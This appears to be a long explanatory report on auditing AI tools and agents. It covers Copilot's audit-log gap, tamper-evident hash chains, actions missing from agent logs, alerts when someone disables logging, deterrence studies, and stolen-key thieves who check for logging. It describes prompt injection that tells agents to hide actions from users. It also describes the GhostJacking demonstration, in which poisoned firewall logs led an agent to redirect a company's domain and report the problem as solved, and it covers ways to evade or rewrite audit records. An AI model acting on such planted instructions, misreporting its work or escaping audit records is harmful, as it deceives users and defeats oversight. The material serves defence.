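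Copilot's log is in doubt at least from Bargury's talk in August 2024 to the fix in August 2025, and the problem may have started earlier. An employer that relied on the log to clear someone during that time should review the case if it matters enough.

The public evidence can't show whether anyone used the defect to steal data. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218* lists only Korman's article as a source. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files*, an AI-generated entry in a public incident monitor, says no specific harm has come to light. That is only slightly reassuring, because the defect removed the log entry that would have been the easiest way to discover a theft.

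### Searching for the request

A request for silence can itself expose the misuser. If an organisation stores prompts, the log contains the request even if it omits the file or action the request was meant to hide. In the Copilot case, an investigator with access to the mailbox copies could have searched them for answers that summarised a document, then checked whether the matching audit records named a file. An investigator might still be able to check old cases this way if the organisation kept the text. The work would be slow, although an AI model could do most of the reading.

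Searching for the request alone would produce too many false alarms. People ask for answers without sources because they want to paste the text into an email or because the references clutter the page. The search is more useful when combined with other signs, such as the use of a sensitive file that the employee has never needed before.

Instructions planted in web pages or emails are a better target, because there is rarely an honest reason for a page or email to tell an AI agent to hide something from its user. The main exceptions are probably articles and training material about prompt injection, which quote such instructions as examples.

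To find a planted instruction, the security team needs the material the agent read as well as the user's prompts. In the shopping agent example, the user's request was innocent. A log that shortens long tool results, as Anthropic's transcripts do by default, may cut off the instruction. A simple keyword search can miss instructions that are encoded or written in another language, and contestants tried both.

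Guardrails can look for the same instructions before the agent acts on them, but a guardrail that blocks an attack without reporting it also leaves a gap in the record. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* argues that tests of a defence should also measure whether it reports blocked attacks to the operator. Without a report, the security team won't know which web page or email contained the instruction, and another agent without the guardrail may read it later.

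### Checking the record against a file server

The most reliable response is to compare the AI tool's record with one the tool didn't write. Suppose a company's assistant reads documents from a file server that keeps its own log. For a given hour, the server's log shows 14 reads under the assistant's login, and the assistant's record lists 11 files.

Subtraction suggests that three entries are missing, but the analyst has to match the records file by file. Ten of the 11 files match a read on the server. The other is a price list that the assistant opened at 1:58 and kept in memory, so the server has no read for it within the hour. That leaves four reads on the server without an entry of their own:

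| Reads on the server | Number | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Files that the assistant also listed | 10 | Normal use |
| Second reads of two long contracts | 2 | The assistant fetched each contract in two parts but listed it once |
| A template | 1 | A search indexer uses the same login |
| A salary spreadsheet at 2:37 | 1 | None |
| Total | 14 | |

Only the salary spreadsheet needs investigation. Comparing totals would have exaggerated the problem here, but could also have hidden it. If the assistant had listed three more files from memory, both totals would have been 14, and the spreadsheet would still have been missing from the assistant's record.

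The server recorded only the assistant's login, so the analyst next looks for the person who was using the assistant at 2:37. The stored prompt may show that this person asked the assistant not to report what it did. The analyst should also check whether the same kind of request leaves files out of other employees' records. If it does, the cause is probably a defect in the product, and the employee may have done nothing wrong. The case for misuse is much stronger if files are missing from only one person's records and that person has no reason to read salaries.

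The opposite mismatch is also worth checking. If the assistant lists a file that the server has no record of it reading, the assistant may have made up the source.

This kind of comparison is easier if the assistant has its own login, the clocks on both systems agree, and both records identify files in the same way. It also requires the file store to record the assistant's reads separately. Korman explains that in the Copilot case, when Copilot opened a file for a user, Microsoft's audit log contained only a Copilot record and no ordinary file-access record. He thinks this is the right design because the user didn't open the file directly, but it meant that when the Copilot record left out a file, the log had no second entry to compare it with.

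Microsoft 365 for IT Pros also points to the Copilot records in users' mailboxes and to an interface that lets software download the history of interactions. Both are worth checking, but all of these records come from Microsoft, and a fault in the list of files could affect more than one of them.

A customer without an independent record can still test the one it has. An administrator can put a harmless file in the system, ask the assistant about it in several ways, and check that the file appears in the record each time. The administrator should repeat the test after major updates, because the maker may change how the assistant builds its answers without telling customers that the log has changed too.

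## How can a log be protected from deletion and alteration?

Someone who has misused an AI tool may try to delete or edit the record of that misuse. An agent that can run commands may be able to do this for them, as in the Australian Signals Directorate's patching example. The basic protection is to keep the log where neither the agent nor the account it runs under can reach it. Cryptography can then show whether an administrator, or anyone else who did reach the log, has changed it.

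### A separate store

The program that carries out the agent's tool calls immediately sends a record of each one to a store on another machine, because an intruder can still alter records waiting on the laptop. The store is append-only, which means it accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes or deletions. The agent's login can add entries but can't read them, since they may contain passwords or show an intruder what the defenders know. Ideally, a different team runs the store. According to *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026), the American standards institute NIST lists separation of duties and protection of audit records among its security controls.

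Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, described a method for machines that can't always send their entries straight away, which today would include a laptop on a plane. The machine seals each entry with a secret key, calculates a new key from the old one, and destroys the old one. The calculation can't be reversed, so an intruder who takes over the machine at noon finds the noon key but can't work out the earlier keys needed to forge the morning's entries.

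*Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, an earlier version of the paper, sets out the limits of any such method. Once an intruder controls the machine, it will log whatever the intruder wants. Cryptography can also reveal deletion but can't prevent it. Preventing deletion requires a medium that nobody can overwrite, such as a write-once disc or paper. Cliff Stoll, who wrote in 1989 about tracking an intruder, had attached a printer to a network computer for this purpose.

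### The hash chain

A hash function, written H, turns a text of any length into a short value. The same text always gives the same value, a small change gives a completely different one, and nobody has a practical way to find two texts with the same value. A hash chain uses this to tie each record to all the earlier ones:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), record i)

The program computes each record's hash from that record and the previous record's hash. The first record has no predecessor, so Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, use the fixed word "GENESIS" in place of the previous hash. Their checking program recalculates the chain from the start and reports the first record that doesn't match.

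Suppose an employee called Dana has an AI assistant open a salary file and email her the contents. She later edits the second record in the log so that it names the holiday rota instead of the salary file. The values below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Original record | Stored value | Value recalculated after Dana's edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Dana starts a session | 7c1e | 7c1e |
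| 2. Assistant opens the salary file | b94a | e358 |
| 3. Assistant sends an email | 20f7 | 5d06 |

The check fails at record 2 because the edited text gives e358 and the log contains b94a. If Dana replaces b94a with e358, the check fails at record 3 instead. But the formula isn't secret, so she can compute the new values herself. If she can also replace 20f7 with 5d06, the check passes.

### A copy of the latest value

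Dana's last step fails if someone else already has a copy of 20f7. That value is enough to reveal a change to any of the three records, so an organisation only needs to store the latest value outside the log, as long as it does so regularly.

In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tampered with a chained log of 10,000 simulated agent actions at ten positions. The chain alone revealed edits and deletions at nine of them but missed those to the final record, because there was no later record to check it against. It never revealed a fork, in which someone keeps two internally consistent versions of the history that share a beginning. When the researchers grouped the records into batches and stored a value for each batch elsewhere, they caught every change.

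Even the nine out of ten probably overstates how well the plain chain works, because the simulated intruder apparently didn't recalculate the later values as Dana did. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system for controlling what agents may do, acknowledges that if someone with enough privileges rewrites the whole log, only an outside copy can reveal it.

The full system took about 48 microseconds to record an action and used 512 bytes of storage, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. The extra time and storage matter little when a model takes seconds to answer. Where to store the value depends on who might dispute the log. For internal investigations, Bindschaedler and colleagues consider write-once storage sufficient. Two companies that agree on a third party can use a timestamping service. If they can't agree on one, a public blockchain is worth considering. Storing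 one value per 100 actions on a cheap network is projected to cost $2.30 per 100,000 actions. At one action per second, that would leave at most the last 100 seconds open to undetected rewriting.

Someone also has to check the log against these copies. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) assumes that whoever keeps the log may be dishonest from the start, and relies on outside auditors who collect the log's published values and demand proof that those values are consistent with each other. The paper points out that tampering can't be detected if nobody examines the log. Checking an ordinary chain is slow because an auditor has to recalculate every record between two values.

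Crosby and Wallach arranged the hashes in a tree instead. The program hashes each record, then hashes those values in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single value remains at the top. To prove that a record is in the log, the keeper supplies that record and the neighbouring value at each level, and the auditor recalculates the path to the top. A tree of 80 million records has about 27 levels. The proof took up 3 kilobytes, compared with as much as 800 megabytes for a chain, which makes frequent checks practical.

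Data protection law may require an organisation to erase some of the text in a log that nobody is supposed to be able to change. In *aiAuthZ*, the chain covers a hash of the text, and the text itself sits in separate encrypted fields. The organisation can wipe those fields after the retention period, and the chain still passes its check. An investigator can then show that the action took place and whether the system allowed it, but can't read the details. Whether such erasure satisfies European law may depend on what the remaining metadata reveals.

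### Actions that never entered the log

A hash chain protects the records in it but gives no information about an action that nobody recorded. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves this by comparing two cases. In the first, an agent sends two approved emails and logs both. In the second, it also sends an unapproved email and doesn't log it. The log, its hashes and its signatures are identical in both cases, so no check that uses only this log can establish that every email was approved.

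Zhao also reports an experiment by Dai and colleagues, who introduced 28 omissions and false entries into the log that an agent's own software kept. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, presumably because the software had chained the false version as it would have chained a true one. A log kept outside the software flagged all 28.

The remedy is a second record kept by a system that the agent doesn't control, such as the file server in the earlier comparison. In a teaching example by Zhao, an agent's signed log passes every check and lists three emails with attachments to outside addresses. The company's mail gateway, however, recorded four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that bypasses the log, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The gateway's record could show which of these happened if it also included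 the program that sent each email.

A claim about an agent is easier to disprove than to prove. If a company promises that a human approves every outside email, an investigator can disprove this by finding one email that is missing from a complete record of approvals. To prove that it keeps the promise, the company needs a gateway that every outside email has to pass through. Zhao advises buyers who hear of "tamper-proof logs" to ask which record the agent does not write.

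### Alerts on changes to the logging itself

An intruder who can't alter old records may still be able to stop new ones. On Amazon Bedrock, anyone with the right permissions can turn off the invocation log, which is the only log that contains the text of prompts and answers. The general account log records this change, so a security team can set up an alert for it.

Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Model Invocation Logging Disabled or Modified* (2026) raises an alert when someone deletes or overwrites the settings of the invocation log. It covers overwriting because an intruder could leave the log on but send it to storage that the defenders don't watch. Elastic rates the alert high severity because all its rules that examine Bedrock prompts and answers depend on this log.

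Splunk's *AWS Bedrock Delete Model Invocation Logging Configuration* covers only deletion, so it would miss a redirected log. The rule is off by default. Once enabled, it runs hourly and searches the period from 70 to 10 minutes earlier, so an intruder could have between ten minutes and over an hour before the alert. Unlike Elastic's rule, it also detects refused deletion attempts, which may be the first sign of a stolen login.

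Administrators set off both rules when they move logs to new storage, change a retention policy or clean up an old project. The technical event is the same, so the investigator has to look at the circumstances:

- which user made the change, from which address and with which software;
- whether that person had a reason to make it, such as a planned migration;
- whether the organisation still owns and monitors the place where the logs now go.

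If the log of call text appears to have been turned off improperly, the first step is to turn it back on. Investigators can use the account log to see which models the intruder called while the text log was off, but the text of those calls is lost.

Splunk suggests keeping a list of administrators whose changes don't raise an alert. That would reduce false alarms, but an intruder with one of those administrators' logins could turn off the log unnoticed. Exempting a particular planned change, as Elastic suggests, is safer. Few people need permission to turn off the log, and an organisation can withhold it from the keys that applications use every day.

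These alerts work only if the product records changes to its own logging. Datadog found that Microsoft's Copilot Studio sometimes failed to record them.

### Five conditions for a sound audit

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, treat protection from tampering as one of five conditions for a defensible audit of an agent:

- **Action recoverability:** the record shows what the agent did in enough detail to reconstruct it.
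- **Lifecycle coverage:** it includes the surrounding steps, such as blocked attempts, retries and approvals.
- **Policy checkability:** it has the fields an auditor needs to decide whether an action broke a rule.
- **Responsibility attribution:** it connects the action to the people, agents and tools behind it.
- **Evidence integrity:** an auditor can tell whether someone has altered it.

Suppose a log shows that an agent read customer records and sent an email with a manager's approval, but omits that a policy check blocked an earlier draft and that the agent then reworded it and tried again. An auditor would take this for a routine email, although the agent may have been working around the policy. If a rule requires approval and a log has no field for approvals, the auditor can't tell whether anyone broke the rule, however many other events it records.

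Nian and colleagues grade log integrity on a scale that runs from no protection, through append-only and hash-chained logs, to signed logs that an outsider can check. The scale is useful for comparing products, but Zhao's argument applies even to the highest grade, because a signed log can still omit the action that matters.

Aegis is a program that checks each tool call before it runs and adds it to a signed hash chain. Tests of it have been cited as evidence that keeping good records is practical. Aegis delayed a call by a median of 8.3 milliseconds, blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set, and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. At that error rate, a session of 100 harmless calls would have about a 70% chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors were independent. Because the attacks were prepared in advance, the tests are weak evidence of how Aegis would perform against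 someone trying to evade it.

Their other evidence is less direct. A scan of six open-source agent projects produced 617 security findings, 44% of them critical. Nian and colleagues infer from these flaws in the agents' code that the projects are unlikely to meet the stricter demands of an audit. They also tested whether hidden statistical patterns in text could show which of several agents had written it when the logs were missing. With all agent names removed, the method's accuracy was 21.5% to 24.5%, compared with at most 4.2% for the alternatives. The method might provide a lead, but it can't replace a log.

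### Agents that run for hours or days

A long session eventually exceeds the amount of text a model can handle at once, so the agent's program compresses the older part into a summary. It may also save notes for later sessions or roll back to an earlier state after a mistake. An ordinary log of prompts and tool calls doesn't show what was lost or carried over at these points.

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a web page with a planted instruction. The page is long, so the program compresses the session and drops one of the user's restrictions. The agent saves material from the page to its memory. In a later session, it retrieves that material and does something the user had forbidden. The tool-call log shows the forbidden action, but its cause is in the earlier session.

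One design adds a hash-chained record at eight points where information moves, including when the program reads outside material, compresses the session, writes to memory, acts, or rolls back. When the program compresses the session, it records which of the user's restrictions survived. When it rolls back, it records which saved versions of the files, conversation and memory it restored, and whether the server running the model has also discarded its working state. The paper describing the design cites a study in which leftover state on the server changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases.

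Rollback is another reason to store the audit log separately, because it removes recent history from the session. If the log were part of that history, a routine rollback to undo a mistake would delete the evidence.

Shah and Kathrotia tested the design on 240 simulated runs, half of them with a deliberate fault, such as a reused approval or a dropped restriction.

| Record | Faulty runs detected | Sound runs flagged | Faulty step identified |
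|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Standard OpenTelemetry records | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| New records, fixed checks only | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| New records, all checks | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The median delay ranged from 12.5 to 81.6 microseconds, with compression the slowest, and a record took up about 524 bytes. These timings cover only the fixed checks. To check whether a reworded summary still contains a restriction, the program has to call a model, which takes far longer.

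The detection rates are likely to be lower in practice. Shah and Kathrotia chose six kinds of fault that matched the fields in their records, so the ordinary logs were bound to do badly. There were no false alarms in 120 fault-free runs, but the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 2.5%. The results do show that a complete list of an agent's tool calls can omit the cause of its action. The design leaves two problems open, since an attacker may steer the agent to an unlogged channel or flood the log with events.

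### GhostJacking

Even a complete, unaltered log can be dangerous to an AI system that reads it. Firewalls and error trackers record text that outsiders send, and that text can contain instructions. Tenet, a company that sells protection against rogue agents, demonstrated the problem at the DEF CON hacker conference on 9 August 2026 and named it GhostJacking.

In the main demonstration, Cloudflare's firewall blocked a malicious request and recorded it word for word, as intended. An analyst then asked an AI agent to review the blocked requests. The agent mistook the attacker's text for a security finding, redirected the company's web domain to the attacker and reported the problem as solved. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* reports that this worked nine times out of ten with Claude Code. Tenet achieved similar results with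 data from the monitoring services Datadog and Sentry.

A hash chain does not prevent prompt injection through the log, because the entry accurately records what an outsider sent. SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* quotes Tenet's explanation that the three cases all arise because an AI that reads outside data can also act on it.

It's harder to say how many companies are at risk. Infosecurity Magazine writes that half of the Fortune 500 are vulnerable, but that figure seems to be based on how many of them use Cloudflare or Datadog at all. According to SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections*, Tenet found 48 organisations with a potentially susceptible Cloudflare setup, six of them in the Fortune 500. The tests used Claude Sonnet 4.6, and ten trials are too few to give a precise success rate.

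The most useful defence is to give agents that read logs no power to change anything, as IANS's *'Ghostjacking' Shows How Attackers Can Turn Trusted Data Into AI Commands* (2026) advises. It also advises companies to require human approval for changes to critical systems such as web domains, list every source through which outsiders can feed text to an agent, and give each agent a separate login so that investigators can distinguish its actions from its user's. Tenet adds that agents should have no outbound network access by default, which would stop them from downloading an attacker's program or sending data out.

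Cloudflare (2026) describes a similar separation in its security service, where fixed programs collect the evidence and AI agents only make recommendations to human analysts.

An agent that cannot take actions can still misjudge what it reads. A planted message might cause it to dismiss a real attack, and the AI models that review sessions for misuse have the same weakness. A person should therefore check a sample of the entries the model dismissed, reading the original entries instead of the model's summary.

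Defenders can also clean the text before the agent reads it. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which this stopped attacks made through misleading monitoring data and did not impair the agent's normal work. Defenders should clean only the agent's copy, because the planted text in the original log is evidence of the attack.

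## Do people behave differently when told they are being recorded?

In experiments with decoy computers, intruders who see a notice about monitoring tend to leave sooner, but they come back just as often. The evidence on employees comes mostly from surveys, in which people who expect punishment for breaking security rules are more likely to say that they follow them. These studies didn't involve AI tools, and only some of the results apply to them.

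### Deterrence depends on what people believe

Deterrence theory goes back to the philosopher Cesare Beccaria, who argued in 1764 that people weigh what they could gain from a crime against the punishment they expect. He thought certainty of punishment mattered more than severity, because people don't much fear a harsh penalty they hope to escape. Maimon (2020), in *Deterrence in Cyberspace*, reports that research on ordinary crime largely supports this. A higher chance of getting caught deters people consistently, while longer prison sentences have only a modest effect.

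In its simplest form, the theory predicts that a person will hold back when

believed chance of punishment × believed cost of punishment > expected gain.

Suppose an employee could sell a customer list for $5,000 and would lose $100,000 in earnings if her employer found out. If she puts the chance of being caught at 2%, her expected loss is $2,000 and she goes ahead. A new log might raise the true chance to 60%, but it won't deter her if she has never heard of it. Telling her about the log would deter her if it raised her estimate above 5%.

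She also has to know that selling the list is forbidden. In *Common Misunderstandings of Deterrence Theory in Information Systems Research*, Siponen, Soliman and Vance (2022) point out that a rule can't deter people who don't know about it, and that two people may judge the same punishment very differently.

In 1975 the criminologist Jack Gibbs distinguished absolute deterrence, in which fear of punishment keeps someone from offending at all, from restrictive deterrence, in which people still offend, but less often or with precautions to lower their risk. Car thieves, for example, may choose a car that is harder to recognise. Someone misusing an AI tool might send fewer requests or delete the chat afterwards.

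Scholars disagree about how well deterrence works online. Sceptics argue that attackers are hard to identify and that they learn from experience that punishment is unlikely. Others reply that a defender can influence intruders without identifying them. An intruder who suspects someone has noticed the break-in can expect to lose access to the machine, and may respond by hiding, doing less or leaving.

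### Warnings on decoy computers

*Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System* (Maimon, Alper and colleagues, 2014) reports two experiments with honeypots, decoy computers set up for intruders to break into, on the network of a large American university. Each decoy rejected a set number of an intruder's password guesses and then accepted one. Some decoys then displayed a long legal warning that prohibited unauthorised use, mentioned criminal penalties and stated that the system monitored and recorded its users. The others displayed nothing. Intruders could use a machine for 30 days before the researchers shut them out.

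The first experiment had 86 machines and 1,058 intrusions, and the second had 502 machines and 3,768 intrusions. The warning shortened the intrusions in both. But intruders who saw it were no more likely to leave at once, and they returned as often as intruders who hadn't seen it. The warning had less effect on the length of repeat visits to machines with a fast connection, perhaps because those machines were worth more to an intruder.

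The legal warning combined a prohibition, a threat and a statement about recording, so these experiments can't show which part mattered. In *The Effect of a Surveillance Banner in an Attacked Computer System*, Wilson, Maimon and colleagues (2015) tested a notice closer to one an AI user might see. It contained no threat, only a statement that the system was under continuous surveillance and that "all user activity is being monitored and recorded".

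START's *A Surveillance Banner on Compromised Computer Systems Reduces Hackers’ Active Engagement* (2015) covers 2,942 intrusions into 660 decoy computers over seven months in 2013. Computers that displayed a surveillance notice had an average of 4.48 intrusions, compared with 4.44 for those that didn't. Among intruders who stayed for at least 50 seconds on their first visit, those who saw the notice were 8% less likely to type any commands. Intruders who typed nothing on their first visit were also less likely to type commands on their second if the notice was displayed (38%, compared with 47% without it). The notice didn't deter intruders who had already typed commands, as 67% of them typed again on their second visit with the notice and 63% without it.

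Wilson and colleagues describe this as modest support for restrictive deterrence, which may slightly overstate the evidence. They assigned the notice at random, but it may have affected who stayed for 50 seconds and who typed on the first visit. If it made some nervous intruders type nothing the first time, those people would be counted in the group that had typed nothing and could lower its average on the second visit, even if the notice had no further effect on anyone.

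*Illegal Roaming and File Manipulation on Target Computers* (Testa, Maimon and colleagues, 2017) examined whether intruders on the 502 machines from the second of the 2014 experiments had typed commands that explore a system or change who can use a file. The legal warning made no significant difference to either kind of command across all intruders. It substantially reduced both among intruders who used an ordinary account, but had no effect on those who used an administrator's account.

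This is a problem for defenders, because an intruder with administrator rights can do the most damage, including to the logs. Steinmetz (2017) noted in a commentary, *Ruminations on Warning Banners, Deterrence, and System Intrusion Research*, that most of the intruders had such rights. Of the 553 intrusions, 415 came through an administrator account and 138 through an ordinary one. The researchers didn't assign the accounts at random, so the people who broke into ordinary accounts may already have been easier to deter.

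### Later tests and reviews

*System Trespasser Behavior after Exposure to Warning Messages* (Howell, Maimon and colleagues, 2017) found that warning messages had almost no effect on intruders in a Chinese university network. The study used data from 295 decoy computers that displayed a moral appeal, a legal threat, a vague threat or no message. The researchers expected threatened intruders to check their surroundings earlier, for example by looking up who else was logged in.

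In the 478 intrusions with at least one command, 61% of the intruders who saw no message began with such a check, compared with 56% after the moral appeal and 62% after each of the two threats. Howell and colleagues compared each message with no message on 12 measures, 36 comparisons in all, and found only one statistically significant difference, where chance alone would produce one or two. However, some intruders may not have been able to read the messages, and the analysis left out anyone who was deterred by a message from typing any commands.

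An earlier thesis by Hattie Jones, using the same data, found that the moral appeal reduced the number of commands intruders typed, while both threats increased it. One dataset is too little evidence to recommend moral appeals, but it is a reason not to assume that a sterner warning works better.

Reviewers have drawn different conclusions from the decoy experiments. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime prevention programmes, examined the three American papers and rated warning banners "Ineffective". It found that the banners shortened intrusions slightly but had no significant overall effect on how often they happened or whether intruders typed commands. *What Works in Situational Cybercrime Prevention?* (2021), from the Dutch research institute NSCR, calls the evidence mixed but promising in some areas. Both found that the warnings shortened intrusions, so they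 disagree mainly about whether that is enough to count as success.

NSCR also covers warnings used outside break-ins. In one experiment, a deterrent message halved visits to a website offering barely legal pornography. Other banners were meant to discourage young people from launching attacks that flood a website with traffic. Researchers observed that these attacks, which had been rising, levelled off. These messages were meant to reach people before the act, whereas the intruders in the decoys saw the warning only after breaking in.

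### Intruders who cover their tracks

A notice can also make an intruder more careful to hide. Maimon, Testa and colleagues (2019), in *Predictably Deterrable?*, found that clear signs of surveillance made intruders more likely to try to erase traces of their visit. The decoys had a notice about recording, surveillance software, both or neither. Slides by Maimon, in *Evidence Based Cyber Security*, give the share of machines on which intruders tried to cover their tracks:

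| On the machine | Any attempt | Deleting files | Clearing the command history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 57% | 55% | 25% |
| Software only | 51% | 44% | 11% |
| Notice only | 72% | 72% | 30% |
| Notice and software | 78% | 74% | 26% |

These figures cover 190 machines. Most of the increase was in deleting files, which intruders may also do for other reasons. The slides also report another comparison, apparently on a further 268 machines, in which the notice made no significant difference, so the effect may not be general.

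In these experiments, the machines with monitoring software but no notice most closely resemble a silent log. Intruders on them tried to cover their tracks slightly less often than intruders on machines with neither, so there is no sign that silent monitoring made anyone cautious. Many of them probably never noticed the software.

If people respond to a notice about AI logging in the same way, some will delete their chats or the session files on their laptops. An employer should therefore secure those records before it announces the logging.

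The apparent presence of an administrator had the largest effect in this group of experiments. Across 251 decoys, machines averaged 18.5 intrusions when nobody else seemed to be logged in and 4.3 when an administrator seemed to be. Ordinary users had no such effect, with an average of 23.8 intrusions when one seemed to be logged in and 26.7 when several did. Remrey, Maimon and Cukier also report that an administrator's presence significantly reduced the number of times intruders came back.

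Signs that somebody is reviewing the records may deter people more than a statement that the records exist, though none of these experiments compared the two directly. An administrator who is logged in can remove an intruder within minutes. A notice may have been on the screen for years, and the intruder cannot tell from it whether anyone reads the log.

### Employees

Unlike these intruders, employees have an employer who knows who they are and can dismiss them. D'Arcy, Hovav and Galletta (2009), in *User Awareness of Security Countermeasures and Its Impact on Information Systems Misuse*, surveyed 269 computer users at eight companies. Those who were more aware of computer monitoring, security policies and security training had less intention of misusing the company's systems. The survey suggests that awareness works by making punishment seem more likely and more severe. Severity had the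 stronger effect, although Beccaria would have expected likelihood to matter more. The results also varied with people's moral standards.

The survey measured what people said they intended to do, and an employee who plans to steal data has good reason to hide that from a researcher.

Later research has the same weakness. *A Meta-Analysis of Deterrence Theory in Information Security Policy Compliance Research* (Trang and Brendel, 2019) combined 35 studies with 10,547 observations. Following security rules had a correlation of 0.33 with the perceived certainty of formal punishment and 0.29 with its perceived severity, on a scale where 0 means no connection and 1 means a perfect one. At 0.33, beliefs about certainty account for about 11% of the variation in people's answers. The two correlations are too close to show whether certainty or severity matters more.

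Some of the questions behind these figures came close to asking about logging. One study measured certainty by asking employees whether they agreed that "employee computer practices are properly monitored for policy violations". But employees who agree and follow the rules may have other reasons for following them. People who have broken rules without being caught learn that the monitoring is poor, which would produce the same correlation even if monitoring deterred no one.

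Trang and Brendel found that severity mattered more in studies of malicious or partly malicious acts (0.40) than in the rest (0.24). This is mildly encouraging for employers worried about covert misuse, although Trang and Brendel classified the act as fully malicious in only one study. They found no significant difference between studies that used invented scenarios and studies that asked people about their own behaviour at work. This doesn't show that stated intentions match conduct, because the second group also relied on what employees said, sometimes about what they expected to do.

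Siponen and colleagues reviewed the same field by counting results. Of 67 studies that tested deterrence with data, 26 fully supported it, 27 partly supported it and 14 didn't support it. This count is only a rough guide because it gives small and large surveys equal weight. More worryingly, only one of the 84 articles they reviewed was a field experiment on how punishment affects actual violations.

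That experiment, *Deterrent effects of punishment and training on insider security threats* (Kim, Lee and Kim, 2020), concerned phishing, in which an attacker uses a deceptive message to trick someone into giving away a password or opening a harmful file. According to Siponen and colleagues, the results suggest that employees who are punished for falling for one such message learn not to fall for the next. This is useful evidence about conduct, but people may avoid repeating the mistake because they have become better at spotting the trick, whereas someone who secretly misuses an AI tool already knows what they are doing.

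Monitoring can discourage good behaviour too. Siponen and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Stoycheff and others in which government surveillance deterred people both from illegal activity such as piracy and from discussing politics online. An employee who knows that the company logs its AI assistant might hesitate to ask it how to report a manager's fraud.

Employees may also respond to a notice by switching to private AI accounts, which the employer doesn't log. Suppose 40 employees paste customer records into the company's AI assistant in the month before a new notice, and 25 do so in the month after. The log would look the same whether the other 15 had stopped or had moved to private accounts on their phones. If they had moved, the notice would have made matters worse, because the employer could no longer see what they were sharing.

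An employer could test this by showing a prominent reminder of the monitoring to a random half of its teams a month before the rest. All staff should already know about the monitoring, so that only the reminder differs between the two groups. The employer would then compare the groups' behavior during that month, including how often company computers connected to outside AI services. The test would miss AI use on phones connected to a mobile network, but it would measure behavior, which most of the surveys did not.

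### From a login notice to an AI tool

Many people who misuse AI tools would never see a notice that their use is recorded. A chat assistant can display one when an employee logs in, but when a program calls an AI service with a secret key, normally nobody is watching a screen. In the Nx attack, for example, a notice on a developer's laptop would have had no effect on the script, and logging could have deterred its author only if the author had known about it beforehand.

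Scripts may also have affected the decoy experiments. In the experiment with the recording notice, intruders typed commands in only 1,318 of the 2,942 intrusions. Some of the other intrusions may have come from scripts that were only checking whether a password still worked. Such scripts would come back regardless of what the screen displayed, which could hide a real effect on human intruders.

The human intruders were probably unusual as well. They generally found the decoys by scanning the internet for any machine with a weak password, so they lost little by leaving. A spy who wants one company's documents can't get them elsewhere, and would be harder to deter. Maimon adds that skilled hackers can recognise a honeypot, so these experiments are least informative about the most capable attackers.

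Shortening an intruder's visit also does less to limit the damage when the intruder has an agent. People who left the decoys early had less time to type commands. But in the espionage campaign that Anthropic uncovered in 2025, Claude worked for hours on a database theft that took the human operator only minutes to review. A warning that made the operator log off a few minutes sooner would hardly have reduced the damage if the agent had kept working.

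MITRE claims that logging can discourage intruders from using an AI service in the first place. The decoy experiments don't test this claim, because intruders saw the notice only after they had got in. They show that most intruders who learn of the recording then don't leave immediately, but someone who knew about it in advance might have chosen another target. Some intruders check whether a stolen AI account keeps logs before they use it, which is more direct evidence.

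## Do attackers avoid AI services that keep logs?

Some attackers do. Thieves can often check whether the owner of a stolen AI account logs prompts, and security companies have seen some thieves skip accounts with logging turned on. Others never check, and a few turn logging off. Those who avoid a logged account usually have alternatives, so logging can protect one owner without reducing misuse overall.

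### Why stolen keys are a useful test

LLMjacking, the misuse of stolen AI accounts, is often a small wholesale business. Thieves collect secret keys, many of them from vulnerable web servers or code published by mistake. They run a script to find out which AI models each key can reach, then load the working keys into a proxy, a server that passes on paying customers' requests under the key owners' names. The cloud provider then bills the owners. Markovic (2026), in *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills*, reports bills of more than $100,000 in a day and up to $1 million in total.

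The trade in stolen keys is the closest thing to a field test of MITRE's claim that logging discourages attackers. Amazon Bedrock doesn't log prompts and answers by default, and a thief whose key has the right permissions can check whether logging is on before sending a prompt. Two stolen keys may give access to the same models and differ only in whether their owners log prompts and answers.

Logging makes a key less valuable to a thief because the owner may notice the misuse sooner and cancel the key, and because somebody may read what the thief's customers typed, which hurts sales if those customers are paying for privacy.

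### Thieves who check

*LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024) described the case in MITRE's catalogue that gave the practice its name. The intruders tested which AI services the stolen keys could reach and, where possible, looked up the logging settings. Brucato, who worked at Sysdig, thought they were trying to hide the details of their activity.

He also found signs that the intruders were using an open-source proxy program to share access. The program's makers say that, for "privacy", it won't use an Amazon key with prompt logging turned on. MITRE's entry on logging doesn't mention this case, which could have supported its claim about deterrence.

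According to Permiso's *When AI Gets Hijacked*, the program refuses logged keys by default. Many thieves may therefore avoid these keys because of one developer's choice, and some may never have thought about logs. The owner of a logged key benefits whether or not the thief avoids it deliberately, but a thief who changes the setting or switches to another program may stop avoiding it.

Ian Ahl of Permiso, a security company, told Krebs on Security (2024) that logging is "actually a deterrent" to "at least some" of the people who resell stolen access for sexual chat services, because they check for it immediately.

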